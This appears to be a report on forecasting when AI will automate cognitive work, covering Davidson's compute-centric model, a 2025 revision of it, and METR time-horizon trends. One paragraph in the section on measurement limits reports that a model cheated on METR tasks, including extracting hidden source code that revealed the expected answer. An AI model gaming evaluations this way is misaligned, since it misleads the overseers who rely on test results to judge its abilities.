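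The bunching comes from assuming that every task needs almost the same subtasks and that nothing useful happens below the threshold of 80. If some jobs need far fewer subtasks, or people can easily check and finish an AI's work, automation spreads out over a much wider range of compute. Programmers already use AI for parts of their work and do the rest themselves, so at least in their field the threshold is lower than in the toy model. The argument is stronger for jobs where handing over half the work creates as much new work as it saves. Davidson gave the argument a weight of 4 but no figure in OOM.

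### The results

Davidson's best guess for the gap was about 4 orders of magnitude, based partly on a weighted average of these considerations, though he wouldn't have been surprised by 1 or 8. A gap much below 2 would conflict with how slowly language models had improved with compute and with AI's uneven abilities, while a gap much above 5 would conflict with how much brains gain from size.

The best guess depends on the requirement:

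| Full-automation requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Best guess for the gap |
|---|---|
| 10^30 | 2 to 3 OOM |
| 10^36 (median) | 4 OOM |
| 10^38 or more | 5 to 6 OOM |

If the requirement is low, full automation takes little more compute than the AI of 2022 used, so the gap has to be small. A very high requirement suggests that the hardest tasks need something that takes a lot of compute, such as long training horizons, and that easier tasks don't need it.

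To turn the gap into a takeoff length, Davidson first considered human investment alone. Effective compute would grow by about 0.5 OOM a year on average, so closing a 4 OOM gap would take eight years. His full economic model, in which AI also speeds up research and economic growth, shortened this to about five years. In simulations that varied all the inputs, the median takeoff was 2.9 years, with a tenth of runs below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5. With a median requirement of 10^31, the median takeoff fell to 1.7 years. His final estimate was also about three years, but he widened the range to allow for sudden jumps in capability and for delays that the model leaves out. The median date for AI that could readily automate all cognitive tasks was 2043.

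### Objections to the model

Critics noticed that making only the hardest tasks harder to automate has the odd effect, in the model, of making the first tasks easier. Suppose a forecaster raises the requirement from 10^36 to 10^39 and leaves the 20% point at 10^32, so the gap grows from 4 OOM to 7. Since the model sets the distance from 1% to 20% at half the gap, the 1% point falls from 10^30 to about 3 × 10^28. Investment also takes off earlier, because the model has investors "wake up" when AI can automate about 6% of tasks.

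Davidson chose this rule for convenience. He guessed that the stretch from 1% to 20% was at least as long as the one from 20% to 100%, but assuming so would have ruled out low requirements with fairly wide gaps. He suspected that the gap's size mattered far more than the curve's exact shape. That is a fair defence of his takeoff estimates, but it doesn't help a forecaster who wants to infer the requirement from what AI can do today. Today's models are probably on the lower part of the curve, where this rule determines the shape.

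A related dispute concerns Davidson's conclusion that, for a fixed requirement, a slower takeoff brings full automation sooner. The conclusion holds if the other inputs stay the same. But whatever makes takeoff slow, such as scarce data or the cost of fitting AI into existing work, could also make early AI less useful to researchers. In that case, a slow takeoff could go with a later date for full automation.

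Other critics argued that his dates were too early. Developers might run short of good training data, because of lawsuits or because AI-written text fills the internet. Systems built with methods like those of 2020 might never learn to reason about unfamiliar situations, however much compute they use. Researchers working in parallel might hinder each other more than Davidson assumed, which would add about five years by one calculation. Cheap but mediocre AI might replace workers without raising output much, leaving less money to invest. A war over Taiwan could also cut off the supply of advanced chips.

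Davidson anticipated some of this. He noted that leaving data out of the model could make its takeoff too fast or too slow, depending on how quickly developers could produce more data. The penalty for working in parallel was already one of the three most important inputs in his analysis. He also lengthened his takeoff estimates by about 30% to allow for slow deployment and other friction.

The objection about reasoning is harder to answer within the framework because, if it is right, no amount of compute would have been enough with 2020 methods. If a new method can do things that older ones could not do at any scale, its benefit can't be expressed as a multiple of 2020 FLOP. Progress since 2023 doesn't settle the matter, because developers have both changed their methods and used more compute.

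Davidson also accepted part of the objection that new kinds of work keep appearing. He suggested treating an apparently new task as a new use for an existing task that AI can't yet do, and including such tasks in the requirement. The requirement then changes with the economy, so a forecaster has to predict some of the future that the model is supposed to describe.

### Inputs that events have overtaken

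Of Davidson's figures, the one for algorithmic progress now looks least accurate. He assumed that efficiency doubled every 2.5 years, or grew about 1.3x a year, although he knew that most measurements in particular fields showed it doubling every one to two years. Even at the older standard estimate of 3x a year, it doubles in under eight months. He expected effective compute to grow by 0.7 OOM a year at first and later by 0.4, before counting AI's own contribution. At the working rate of 1.1 OOM a year, a 4 OOM gap takes 3.6 years to close instead of eight.

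The faster rate also brings the present closer to Davidson's requirement. At his pace of algorithmic progress, Grok 4's training run equals 2 × 10^27 FLOP in 2020 terms, which leaves a gap of 8.7 OOM. At 3x a year the gap is 6.9 OOM, and at 6x it is 5.4. Even if 10^36 is right, closing a gap of 6.9 OOM at the working rate takes a little over six years from 2025, so full automation would arrive around 2031 or 2032. That is probably too early, because the final run would need about 8,000 times as much physical compute as Grok 4, and chip supply is growing too slowly for that. But the calculation shows that faster progress explains much of the difference between Davidson's dates and today's earlier ones, even with the same requirement.

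*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on Cotra's forecast, similarly finds that most of the assumptions her contemporaries challenged have held up, but that her central date in the 2050s no longer looks plausible.

Davidson's judgement that AI couldn't readily do even 1% of cognitive tasks also dates from 2023. His best-guess curve puts 1% at 10^30 effective FLOP and 20% at 10^32. Nesov guesses 1.3 × 10^27 physical FLOP for the largest models of 2026. In 2020 terms, that is about 10^30 effective FLOP if algorithms have improved 3x a year, or 6 × 10^31, not far below the 20% point, if they have improved 6x a year. The curve is therefore consistent with a current automated share of 1% or of more than 10%.

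If AI models can already do much more than that, one possible explanation is that full automation requires less compute than Davidson estimated. A 2025 revision of Davidson's model put the median requirement at about 2 × 10^32.

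## The 2025 revision that started from what models could already do

Davidson first estimated the compute needed for full automation, then worked down to what smaller models should be able to do. The revision, an early 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, instead starts from the share of work that AI could already do and adds the rest of Davidson's gap to get the requirement. It also replaces Davidson's growth rates with Epoch AI's faster ones. Together, the two changes moved the predicted date of full automation from 2040 to late 2028.

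### From a share to a requirement

The calculation needs the effective compute of the best models, the share of work they can automate, and a curve connecting the two. To estimate effective compute, the author began with Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model with public training details. Its training compute comes to about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is six times its number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) times the number of tokens in its training data. Adjusting for roughly two and a half years of algorithmic progress at 3x a year raises this to 5 × 10^26 FLOP in terms of 2022 algorithms.

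OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish such details, so he used the prices they charge developers as a rough guide to model size. From these he estimated 5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 10^27 for OpenAI's o1, and he took 10^27 as the late-2024 frontier. Prices also depend on profit margins and running costs, so the estimate could easily be several times too high or too low.

He guessed that these models could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and development, with a plausible range of 1% to 10%. On Davidson's curve, going from 1% to 20% takes 2 OOM, and going from 20% to 100% takes 4 more. If the share grows by a constant factor per OOM between 1% and 20%, then 2.5% is 0.6 OOM above the 1% point. That leaves 5.4 OOM to reach 100%, and 10^27 × 10^5.4 is a little over 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP.

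The same steps give 10^33 for a share of 1% and 3 × 10^31 for a share of 10%. A tenfold error in the share therefore changes the requirement by only about 1.5 OOM, or 17 months at the working rate. An error in the gap changes the requirement by the same number of OOM, so if going from 20% to 100% takes 6 OOM instead of 4, the requirement rises by 2 OOM.

The author found it reassuring that the share matters so little, but this depends on the curve's shape, which Davidson chose largely for convenience. The author himself expected a smoother one. Keeping the 6 OOM between 1% and 100% but changing the path between them gives these requirements:

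| Share in late 2024 | Davidson's curve | Each OOM adds the same number of percentage points | Each OOM multiplies the share by the same factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10^33 | 10^33 | 10^33 |
| 2.5% | 2 × 10^32 | 8 × 10^32 | 6 × 10^31 |
| 10% | 3 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^32 | 10^30 |

At 2.5%, the highest and lowest requirements are about 1 OOM apart, which fits the author's finding that the shape had little effect on his dates. At 10%, they are 2.5 OOM apart.

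Part of the drop from 10^36 may also come from a change of units. Davidson's study gives that figure in terms of 2020 algorithms, but his interactive model, which the author used, labels the same number "2022 algorithms". At 3x a year, algorithms became nine times as efficient between 2020 and 2022, so 2 × 10^32 in 2022 terms is about 2 × 10^33 in 2020 terms. If the 10^36 figure is in 2020 terms, the requirement fell by 2.7 OOM rather than 3.7.

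These problems matter less for the date, which depends on the gap between the late-2024 models and the requirement. If those models really had 10^28 effective FLOP, the requirement would also be ten times as high, and the gap would still be 5.4 OOM. Closing it at 1.1 OOM a year takes about five years, until late 2029. The revised model's date is a year earlier because AI speeds up research towards the end.

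### What moves the date

With Davidson's preferred inputs, the interactive model gives 2040, slightly earlier than the 2043 median of his simulations. The author also ran it with each change alone:

| Change to the model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and algorithms | Late 2034 |
| Requirement lowered to 2 × 10^32 | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Faster growth alone brings the date forward by about five years, but by only about three if the requirement has already been lowered. Lowering the requirement brings it forward by eight years alone and by six after the growth rates have changed. The author attributes about half of the total change to faster growth, which he calls uncontroversial, but by his own dates the lower requirement, which is more debatable, accounts for more of it. Epoch AI's GATE model, which also bases its requirement on the brain,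 gives 2034 with its median inputs, close to the result for faster growth alone.

In Davidson's model, each doubling of research inputs (researchers and the compute for their experiments) produces 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency. The 2025 revision has these inputs grow 2.4x a year, a rate chosen to reproduce Epoch AI's figure of 3x a year for algorithmic efficiency (2.4^1.25 is about 3).

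The revision changes the arrival date much more than the length of takeoff. It keeps Davidson's gap of 4 orders of magnitude between 20% and 100% automation, but AI crosses that gap in two to three years instead of four.

The author built his scenarios in a spreadsheet, which gave more precise yearly figures than the model but left out the model's feedback loops. He added AI's contribution to research by hand for roughly the last year before full automation.

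| | Aggressive | Central | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research tasks, late 2024 | 10% | 2.5% | 1% |
| Gap from 1% to 100% | 4.5 OOM | 6 OOM | 8 OOM |
| Requirement (2022 algorithms) | About 2 × 10^30, by interpolation | 2 × 10^32 | 10^35 |
| Growth in training compute | Stays at current rate | Slows from 4x to 2.5x a year by about 2029 | Slows to 1.5x a year by the early 2030s |
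| Algorithmic progress | Stays at 3x a year | About 3x a year, slowing later | 1.5x a year throughout |
| Full automation | End of 2026 | 2027 or 2028 | 2035 or 2036 |

The aggressive date is hard to reproduce. If the narrower curve keeps Davidson's proportions, the remaining gap is 3.3 OOM, which takes three years to close at 12x a year. Closing it in two would require a different curve, or AI contributing heavily to its own development early on. The conservative scenario is a long slump in which training runs grow by only 3 OOM between GPT-4 and 2035.

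Starting from an observed share also reverses how the gap affects the timing of full automation. In Davidson's model, with the requirement held fixed, a narrower gap delays full automation because AI can help less with research along the way. The revision holds the current share fixed instead, so a narrower gap lowers the requirement and brings full automation forward.

The central scenario also depends on someone building enough computing power. If algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year, by the end of 2028 they would be about 2,000 times as efficient as in 2022. A model with 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP would then take about 10^29 physical FLOP to train, 200 times as much as Grok 4. The author expected energy supply to become a constraint at about that size, and money, chip production and data to become constraints at around 10^30 physical FLOP. Faster algorithmic progress in the final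 year would allow a smaller training run.

### Where the 2.5% comes from

The revision's best evidence about AI research came from METR. In July 2024, METR reported that GPT-4o and an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet could do software, cybersecurity and research tasks about as well as a fairly good researcher working for 30 minutes. That November it released RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research engineering. Given a similar amount of time, a later Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview scored about as well as human researchers did in four hours, at roughly a tenth of the cost. Extra time helped people much more than it helped the models.

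These results show that the models could do some useful research engineering, but they don't imply a share of 2.5%. To convert a RE-Bench score into a share, a forecaster would need to know how much of a researcher's work resembles the test and what that part is worth. The tests also give the model a defined problem and a way to score the answer, whereas researchers must decide which problems are worth working on and often spend weeks finding out whether they chose well.

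Epoch AI's interviews with AI researchers in companies, universities and nonprofits suggest what kind of work AI will automate in the short term, but not how much. The researchers agreed that short-term automation would come mainly through software engineering, and much less through AI proposing hypotheses. They disagreed about when AI would automate much of their field.

The author also used pay as a check. For a researcher who earns $500,000 a year, 1% of the work is worth $5,000 a year, or a little over $400 a month. He thought researchers would probably pay at least that much for their AI tools, so 1% seems reasonable as a lower figure. At 2.5% the value is about $1,000 a month, and at 10% it is over $4,000. But people may also pay for AI because it lets them do more of a task than they would have done by hand, so their willingness to pay can overstate the share of existing work that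 AI replaces.

The author concedes that the share is hard to estimate from data and that the true figure could be 0.25% or 15%. If the lower part of Davidson's curve continues below 1%, the requirement would be about 8 × 10^33 at 0.25% and 1.5 × 10^31 at 15%. The difference is 2.7 OOM, or two and a half years at the working rate.

### From AI research to the whole economy

The 2.5% refers to AI research, while the requirement is supposed to cover all cognitive work. Davidson expected AI to automate AI research first. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he gave a 50% chance that AI would go from performing 20% to 100% of the economy's cognitive tasks in under three years, but only a 30% chance for the same transition within AI research. The economy's transition is faster because, when it begins, AI is already doing more than 20% of AI research and speeding up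 its own development.

If models can do 2.5% of AI research, they can probably do less than 2.5% of everything else, which puts them lower on the economy's curve. In Davidson's model, AI can do 6% of economic tasks at about the time it can do 20% of AI research. At that ratio, 2.5% of AI research corresponds to roughly 0.75% of the economy. This raises the compute requirement to about 1.5 × 10^33, an increase of 0.8 OOM, or about nine months.

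The real difference could be larger. AI research involves a lot of programming, which suits AI because data is plentiful and results are easy to check. Settling a staffing dispute at a hospital has neither advantage. If late-2024 models could do only 0.25% of the economy's cognitive tasks, the requirement would be about 8 × 10^33, again assuming the curve continues below 1%.

In the model, AI automates research one to two years before it automates the remaining tasks. The author's scenarios mostly track research alone, so they leave out this delay. They also leave out the help that AI gives researchers before the final year, and he expected the two omissions to partly cancel. Both adjustments are plausible, but he gives no calculation to show that they are similar in size.

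### A gap that nobody has measured

The revision takes its 6 OOM from Davidson's judgement in 2023. The late-2024 models can't test that figure, because a single observation shows where AI is on the curve but not how steep the curve is. Measuring the share in the same way for a later model would give a slope for the lower part of the curve, but the distance to the last tasks would still be an extrapolation.

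Davidson had also paired lower requirements with narrower gaps, down to 2 to 3 OOM for a requirement of 10^30. The revision lowers the requirement by several OOM but keeps the gap Davidson paired with the old requirement. Reapplying Davidson's pairing to each new result until the requirement settles gives a requirement of about 4 × 10^30 and a remaining gap of about 3.6 OOM. At the working rate, AI would cross that gap by about spring 2028, even without an AI speed-up.

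This shouldn't count as a better estimate, because the pairing was itself a judgement. But it shows that entering the current share into Davidson's framework doesn't by itself produce 2 × 10^32. A forecaster who keeps the 6 OOM assumes that the hardest tasks need about as much extra compute as Davidson thought, even though the first tasks needed less than he expected.

The author thought the gap from 1% to 100% automation could be as small as 1 OOM or as large as 12. The smallest values have since become untenable, because a 1 OOM gap would put the requirement at about 8 × 10^27 effective FLOP, which Grok 4 passed in 2025. With a 12 OOM gap, late-2024 models would have been almost 11 OOM short, and closing that distance would take about ten years even if growth never slowed.

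He named other weaknesses that changing the gap would not fix. The model assumes that developers can train and deploy a better AI immediately, which probably makes takeoff too fast. It also leaves out slow adoption by firms and the possibility that governments or companies decide to slow down. It treats better algorithms as a simple multiplier on compute, which may be wrong if some of them stop helping in larger models. But he also thought reasoning models might raise algorithmic progress from 3x a year to 10x or more, which would make the aggressive scenario more likely.

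### The predictions for 2025 and 2026

The central scenario had AI able to automate at least 10% of AI research tasks by the end of 2025 and at least 20% by the end of 2026, though the conclusion mentions 30% for 2026. These figures follow closely from the curve, on which a year of 12x growth takes AI from 2.5% to about 12% and a second year takes it to around 30%.

METR's later range of 25% to 50% for January 2026 is well above the predicted 10%. If that range is right, either late-2024 models could do more than 2.5% or the lower part of the curve is steeper than Davidson assumed. But METR's figures are also guesses, and METR and Davidson may have counted different things as automated, so we can't tell from the comparison which explanation is correct.

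Some of the predictions for 2025 are easier to check:

- The author expected the revenue of the leading AI companies to grow 3x to 10x during the year. Epoch AI's data showed growth of about 4.1x a year.
- He expected Anthropic to reach AI Safety Level 3, the level in its safety policy for models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of autonomy. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with Level 3 protections, though as a precaution.
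- The revised model had the main 2025 model using about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4. GPT-5 probably used about five times as much, and Grok 4 about 24 times.
- He expected OpenAI to release o4 but not o5. OpenAI released o4-mini and then moved on to GPT-5.

He underestimated costs. In the central scenario, developers trained the models of 2027 in data centres that cost about $10 billion to build, and he later agreed with a reader that the data centres would very likely cost more. He also later estimated that GPT-4.5's final training run cost only about 5% of what OpenAI spent on compute in 2024, when he had previously thought the share was closer to half.

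If the aggressive scenario was right, by about the end of 2025 AI should have beaten human researchers or scored close to perfect on nearly every cognitive benchmark from 2024 or earlier, including the first three levels of FrontierMath. Models were still failing many of those problems then. The scenario's date for full automation, the end of 2026, is less than three months away, and people still do most paid cognitive work.

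Several of the central predictions for 2026 are too vague to score. The author expected most of society to "wake up" to AGI, some industries to announce mass layoffs because of AI, and people to trust AI with strong first drafts of academic research and financial models. He gave no threshold for any of these and said he had no good sense of how large the layoffs would be. People in different jobs could disagree about whether society had woken up, and their answers wouldn't help much in estimating how many OOM remain.

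## Estimating the requirement from the length of tasks models complete

The 2025 revision relied on a guessed share at a single date, whereas task lengths give forecasters a longer record. METR has measured the length of tasks that models released since 2019 can complete, and AI Futures Project extends that trend to estimate how much effective compute it would take to automate coding.

### How METR measures a time horizon

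A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first pays people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have about five years of relevant experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, and uses an expert's estimate for some tasks where it has no reliable times. It then gives the model six tries at each task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

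P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(log₂ H − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the model succeeds half the time, so H is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives an 80% success rate.

A model's time horizon can be much shorter at high reliability than at 50%. METR originally estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% reliability and 25 minutes for 80%, as reported on LessWrong in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). A curve through those points has a β of about 0.57, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a factor of 1.8. That curve would put GPT-5's 99% horizon at about half a minute. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

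A horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI works on it. When AI agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of completing every two-hour task. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

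### From four minutes to sixteen hours

Most of the figures below come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a summary of METR's data file.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3 hours |
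| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. In January 2026, it moved to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, which gave a doubling time of 89 days measured from 2024 and 131 days measured from 2023 (METR 2026). *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of that release, puts recent growth at about 10x a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about 3x a year before 2024. The AI Futures Project uses a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months.

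Much of the spread comes from where the trend starts. On the figures above, horizons doubled every 4.7 months between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, and every 3.4 months between o1 and Opus 4.6. But METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and if the true value is 5.3 hours, the doubling time since o1 is also 4.7 months.

Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty for AI, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbed almost linearly, so the tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A trend that starts with GPT-4 includes several of these easy doublings of task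 length, which won't recur. But they can't explain the fast growth since o1, because o1 had already passed 30 minutes.

### Limits of the measurements

Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, so METR could no longer put a tight upper limit on the model's ability. METR also has few long tasks, and its figures for how long they take humans are more often guesses. Cotra, who now works at METR, says in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. In January she had expected the best horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

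The trend is more certain than the individual time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in human completion times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler did not test whether METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks. If it did, it has understated the length of those tasks relative to the easier ones, and the true trend is steeper.

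Evaluators also have to choose how to score cheating. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating attempts. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested in the same agent setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Counting such a run as a success overstates the model's skill, but counting it as a failure may understate it, because the model might have solved the task without cheating.

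Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the human sample is small and biased, and that the tasks are unrealistic. A program can score all of them, none involves coordinating with other agents, and few penalize mistakes. METR says much the same about its tasks. It also warns that its human times are for people new to a project, such as freelancers, who would take longer than someone who does that work every day.

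OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses internal records to estimate how often the company's agents complete real research tasks unaided. It estimates that from March to October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's kind of curve to each month's two success rates gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, or a doubling every five months. These horizons are rough because each curve is fitted to only two points, but the October figure is less than a seventh of the 16 hours that Mythos Preview had reached on METR's tasks in the spring.

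The gap may be wider where reliability matters more. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay by Ramez Naam, finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

METR has been changing what it tests. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, summarised by METR (2026), used five tasks, including a budget-limited version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. In November it published a broader update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title includes the warning that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, the update includes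 much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### How the AI Futures Model gets a compute requirement

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a forecasting model that AI Futures Project released in December 2025, with separate forecasts by Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. In the model's three stages, AI first automates coding, then acquires the "research taste" to choose good directions and experiments, and finally improves itself without human researchers. Horizons matter for the first stage, which ends with the Automated Coder, an AI so capable that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it.

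Davidson took his requirement from the brain. The AI Futures Model takes its own from the horizon trend, in four steps:

1. Convert each tested model's release date into effective compute, using estimates of how fast training compute and algorithms were improving.
2. Fit a curve of time horizon against effective compute. Its slope gives the OOM needed for each doubling.
3. Choose the horizon that would be long enough for an Automated Coder.
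4. Extend the curve to that horizon and read off the effective compute.

To get a date, the model then simulates how quickly developers will reach that amount. It allows for slower growth in compute and in the number of researchers, and for AI speeding up the research. Kokotajlo and Lifland run it many times with different inputs, some based on data and the rest on intuition.

The simulation can affect the forecast as much as the horizon data. An earlier model from the same group, built for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, also extrapolated horizons and predicted a "superhuman coder", a somewhat more demanding milestone, in January 2027. With Lifland's median inputs, the new model gives December 2031. About two years of this five-year difference come from a smaller speed-up from AI before coding is fully automated, partly because the old model left out diminishing returns to research. Slower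 growth in compute and staff adds about a year, and counting experiment compute as a separate input adds another. New parameter estimates, mostly about horizon growth, add the remaining year.

### A worked example

This report's own calculation is much simpler than AI Futures Project's simulation. Suppose the 50% horizon is 16 hours and doubles every four months, and effective compute grows by 1.1 OOM a year. The horizon then doubles three times a year, so each doubling takes 1.1 ÷ 3, or about 0.37 OOM of effective compute.

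| Target horizon | Doublings from 16 hours | Effective compute still needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 1.2 OOM | 1.1 years |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 2.6 OOM | 2.3 years |
| Three work-years (6,000 hours) | 8.6 | 3.1 OOM | 2.9 years |

Counting from March 2026, when METR tested Mythos Preview, models would be able to complete tasks a work-year long by mid-2028. If Mythos Preview had 1.3 × 10^27 effective FLOP in 2026 terms, which is Nesov's guess for the largest models of that year, tasks of that length would require about 5 × 10^29 effective FLOP.

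The 2025 revision's requirement for full automation is 2 × 10^32 in 2022 terms. If algorithms have improved 3x a year since 2022, that is 2.5 × 10^30 in 2026 terms, about 0.7 OOM above the result for coding. That ordering would be plausible, since coding is only part of cognitive work. But if algorithms have improved 6x a year, the requirement falls to 1.5 × 10^29. Full automation would then need less compute than coding alone, so at least one of the inputs would have to be wrong.

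The estimate is proportional to the doubling time. Work-year tasks are 1.9 OOM away if task length doubles every 89 days, and 4.5 OOM away if it doubles every seven months.

The growth rate of 1.1 OOM a year affects the size of the compute requirement, but it affects the date only if it changes. Provided both trends continue, seven doublings at four months each take 28 months, however much compute each one uses. There are signs that compute growth has changed. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) describes a METR investigation which found that a capability index for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. If growth in effective compute has sped up by the same factor, to 2.1 OOM a year, each four-month doubling takes 0.7 OOM, and reaching tasks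 that take a work-year requires 4.9 OOM. The date stays in mid-2028 unless the pace slows.

The example also uses a 50% success rate, which is easier to meet than the 80% rate in the AI Futures Model. If Mythos Preview's curve has the same shape as GPT-5's, its 80% horizon is about three hours. Starting from there would add 2.5 doublings, or 0.9 OOM, and delay a work-year horizon to spring 2029. On OpenAI's research tasks, the 50% horizon is 2.2 hours and doubles every five months. At that rate, a work-year horizon is 4.5 OOM and about four years away, in late 2030.

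### If each doubling is easier than the last

All these figures assume that every doubling takes the same amount of compute. If the first doubling instead takes d OOM and each later one takes r times as much as the one before, n doublings take d(1 − r^n) ÷ (1 − r) OOM. When r is below 1, the total never exceeds d ÷ (1 − r), however long the horizon. With d at 0.37 and r at 0.9, 3.7 OOM more compute would be enough for any horizon.

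| Target horizon | Each doubling 10% harder | Same | 10% easier | 20% easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-year | 3.5 OOM | 2.6 OOM | 1.9 OOM | 1.4 OOM |
| Three work-years | 4.6 OOM | 3.1 OOM | 2.2 OOM | 1.6 OOM |
| 100 work-years | 9.8 OOM | 5.0 OOM | 2.8 OOM | 1.7 OOM |

Thomas Kwa, whose simpler METR model supplied one of the growth rates behind the working figure, reports that changing this parameter alone can move the AI Futures Model's date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. No existing measurement determines its value precisely. The difference between r = 0.9 and r = 1 builds up over many doublings, and METR has too few long tasks to detect it at the point where it would start to matter.

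In theory, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially if AI eventually outperforms people on tasks of every length, because its horizon would then be infinite, and an exponential never becomes infinite in finite time. A plausible mechanism is error correction. An agent fails at long tasks because its mistakes accumulate, and once it can reliably notice and repair them, a task that is twice as long isn't much harder. METR's trend has also steepened since 2024.

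Kokotajlo accepts the theory but is inclined to doubt that the recent speed-up confirms it. Progress on other benchmarks sped up at the same time, including some where nobody expects this kind of acceleration. The surge in reinforcement learning since 2024 may also explain the speed-up. If it does, growth should fall back towards its long-run rate, because developers can't keep scaling reinforcement learning at that pace. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which would reach infinity in finite time. Fithian's results also favour an exponential, since difficulty kept rising almost linearly beyond 30 minutes, although there are too few of the longest tasks to rule out a later bend.

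With a plain exponential and his other inputs unchanged, Kokotajlo's forecast for the Automated Coder moves five years later, to 2034. Using the recent four-month doubling time brings it back to 2030. The trend will probably accelerate at some horizon, but the theory doesn't determine whether that horizon is a week or a decade, so the constant-cost column is the safer starting point for the next few doublings.

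The horizon needed for full automation is no better known. Kokotajlo asks whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough, or whether it would have to be 100 years. If every doubling of the horizon is equally hard, raising the target from one work-year to 100 adds 2.4 OOM to the compute requirement. If each doubling is 20% easier than the last, it adds only 0.3 OOM.

It's possible that no finite horizon on these tasks would be enough. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. A software engineer at an AI company also has to find out what colleagues want, notice when a request makes no sense, and keep old systems working. An AI could complete year-long tasks of METR's kind and still fail at these things, so the method works only if these skills improve along with the horizon. Kokotajlo regards any choice of target horizon as a guess, and would rather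 extrapolate measured speed-ups in coding if enough good data existed. He also gives some weight to AI revenue.

### The revision of early 2026

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The update switched to METR's newer task suite, added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and shortened the estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

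In the constant-cost example, the lower target removes 1.6 doublings, which is 0.6 orders of magnitude or about six months. The faster doubling time probably matters more. Nine doublings take a little over four years at 5.5 months each, but three years at four months each.

Both changes drew on Opus 4.6, first as a point on the trend and then as a reason to lower the target. The two uses are separate if the model was more useful in practice than its horizon suggested, and AI Futures Project did see coding agents become much more useful that winter. If Kokotajlo was mainly impressed by the 12-hour score, he counted one noisy measurement twice. Lifland's median moved by about as much without the same change to the target, which suggests that the revision doesn't depend on that change.

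### Tasks that are easy to check

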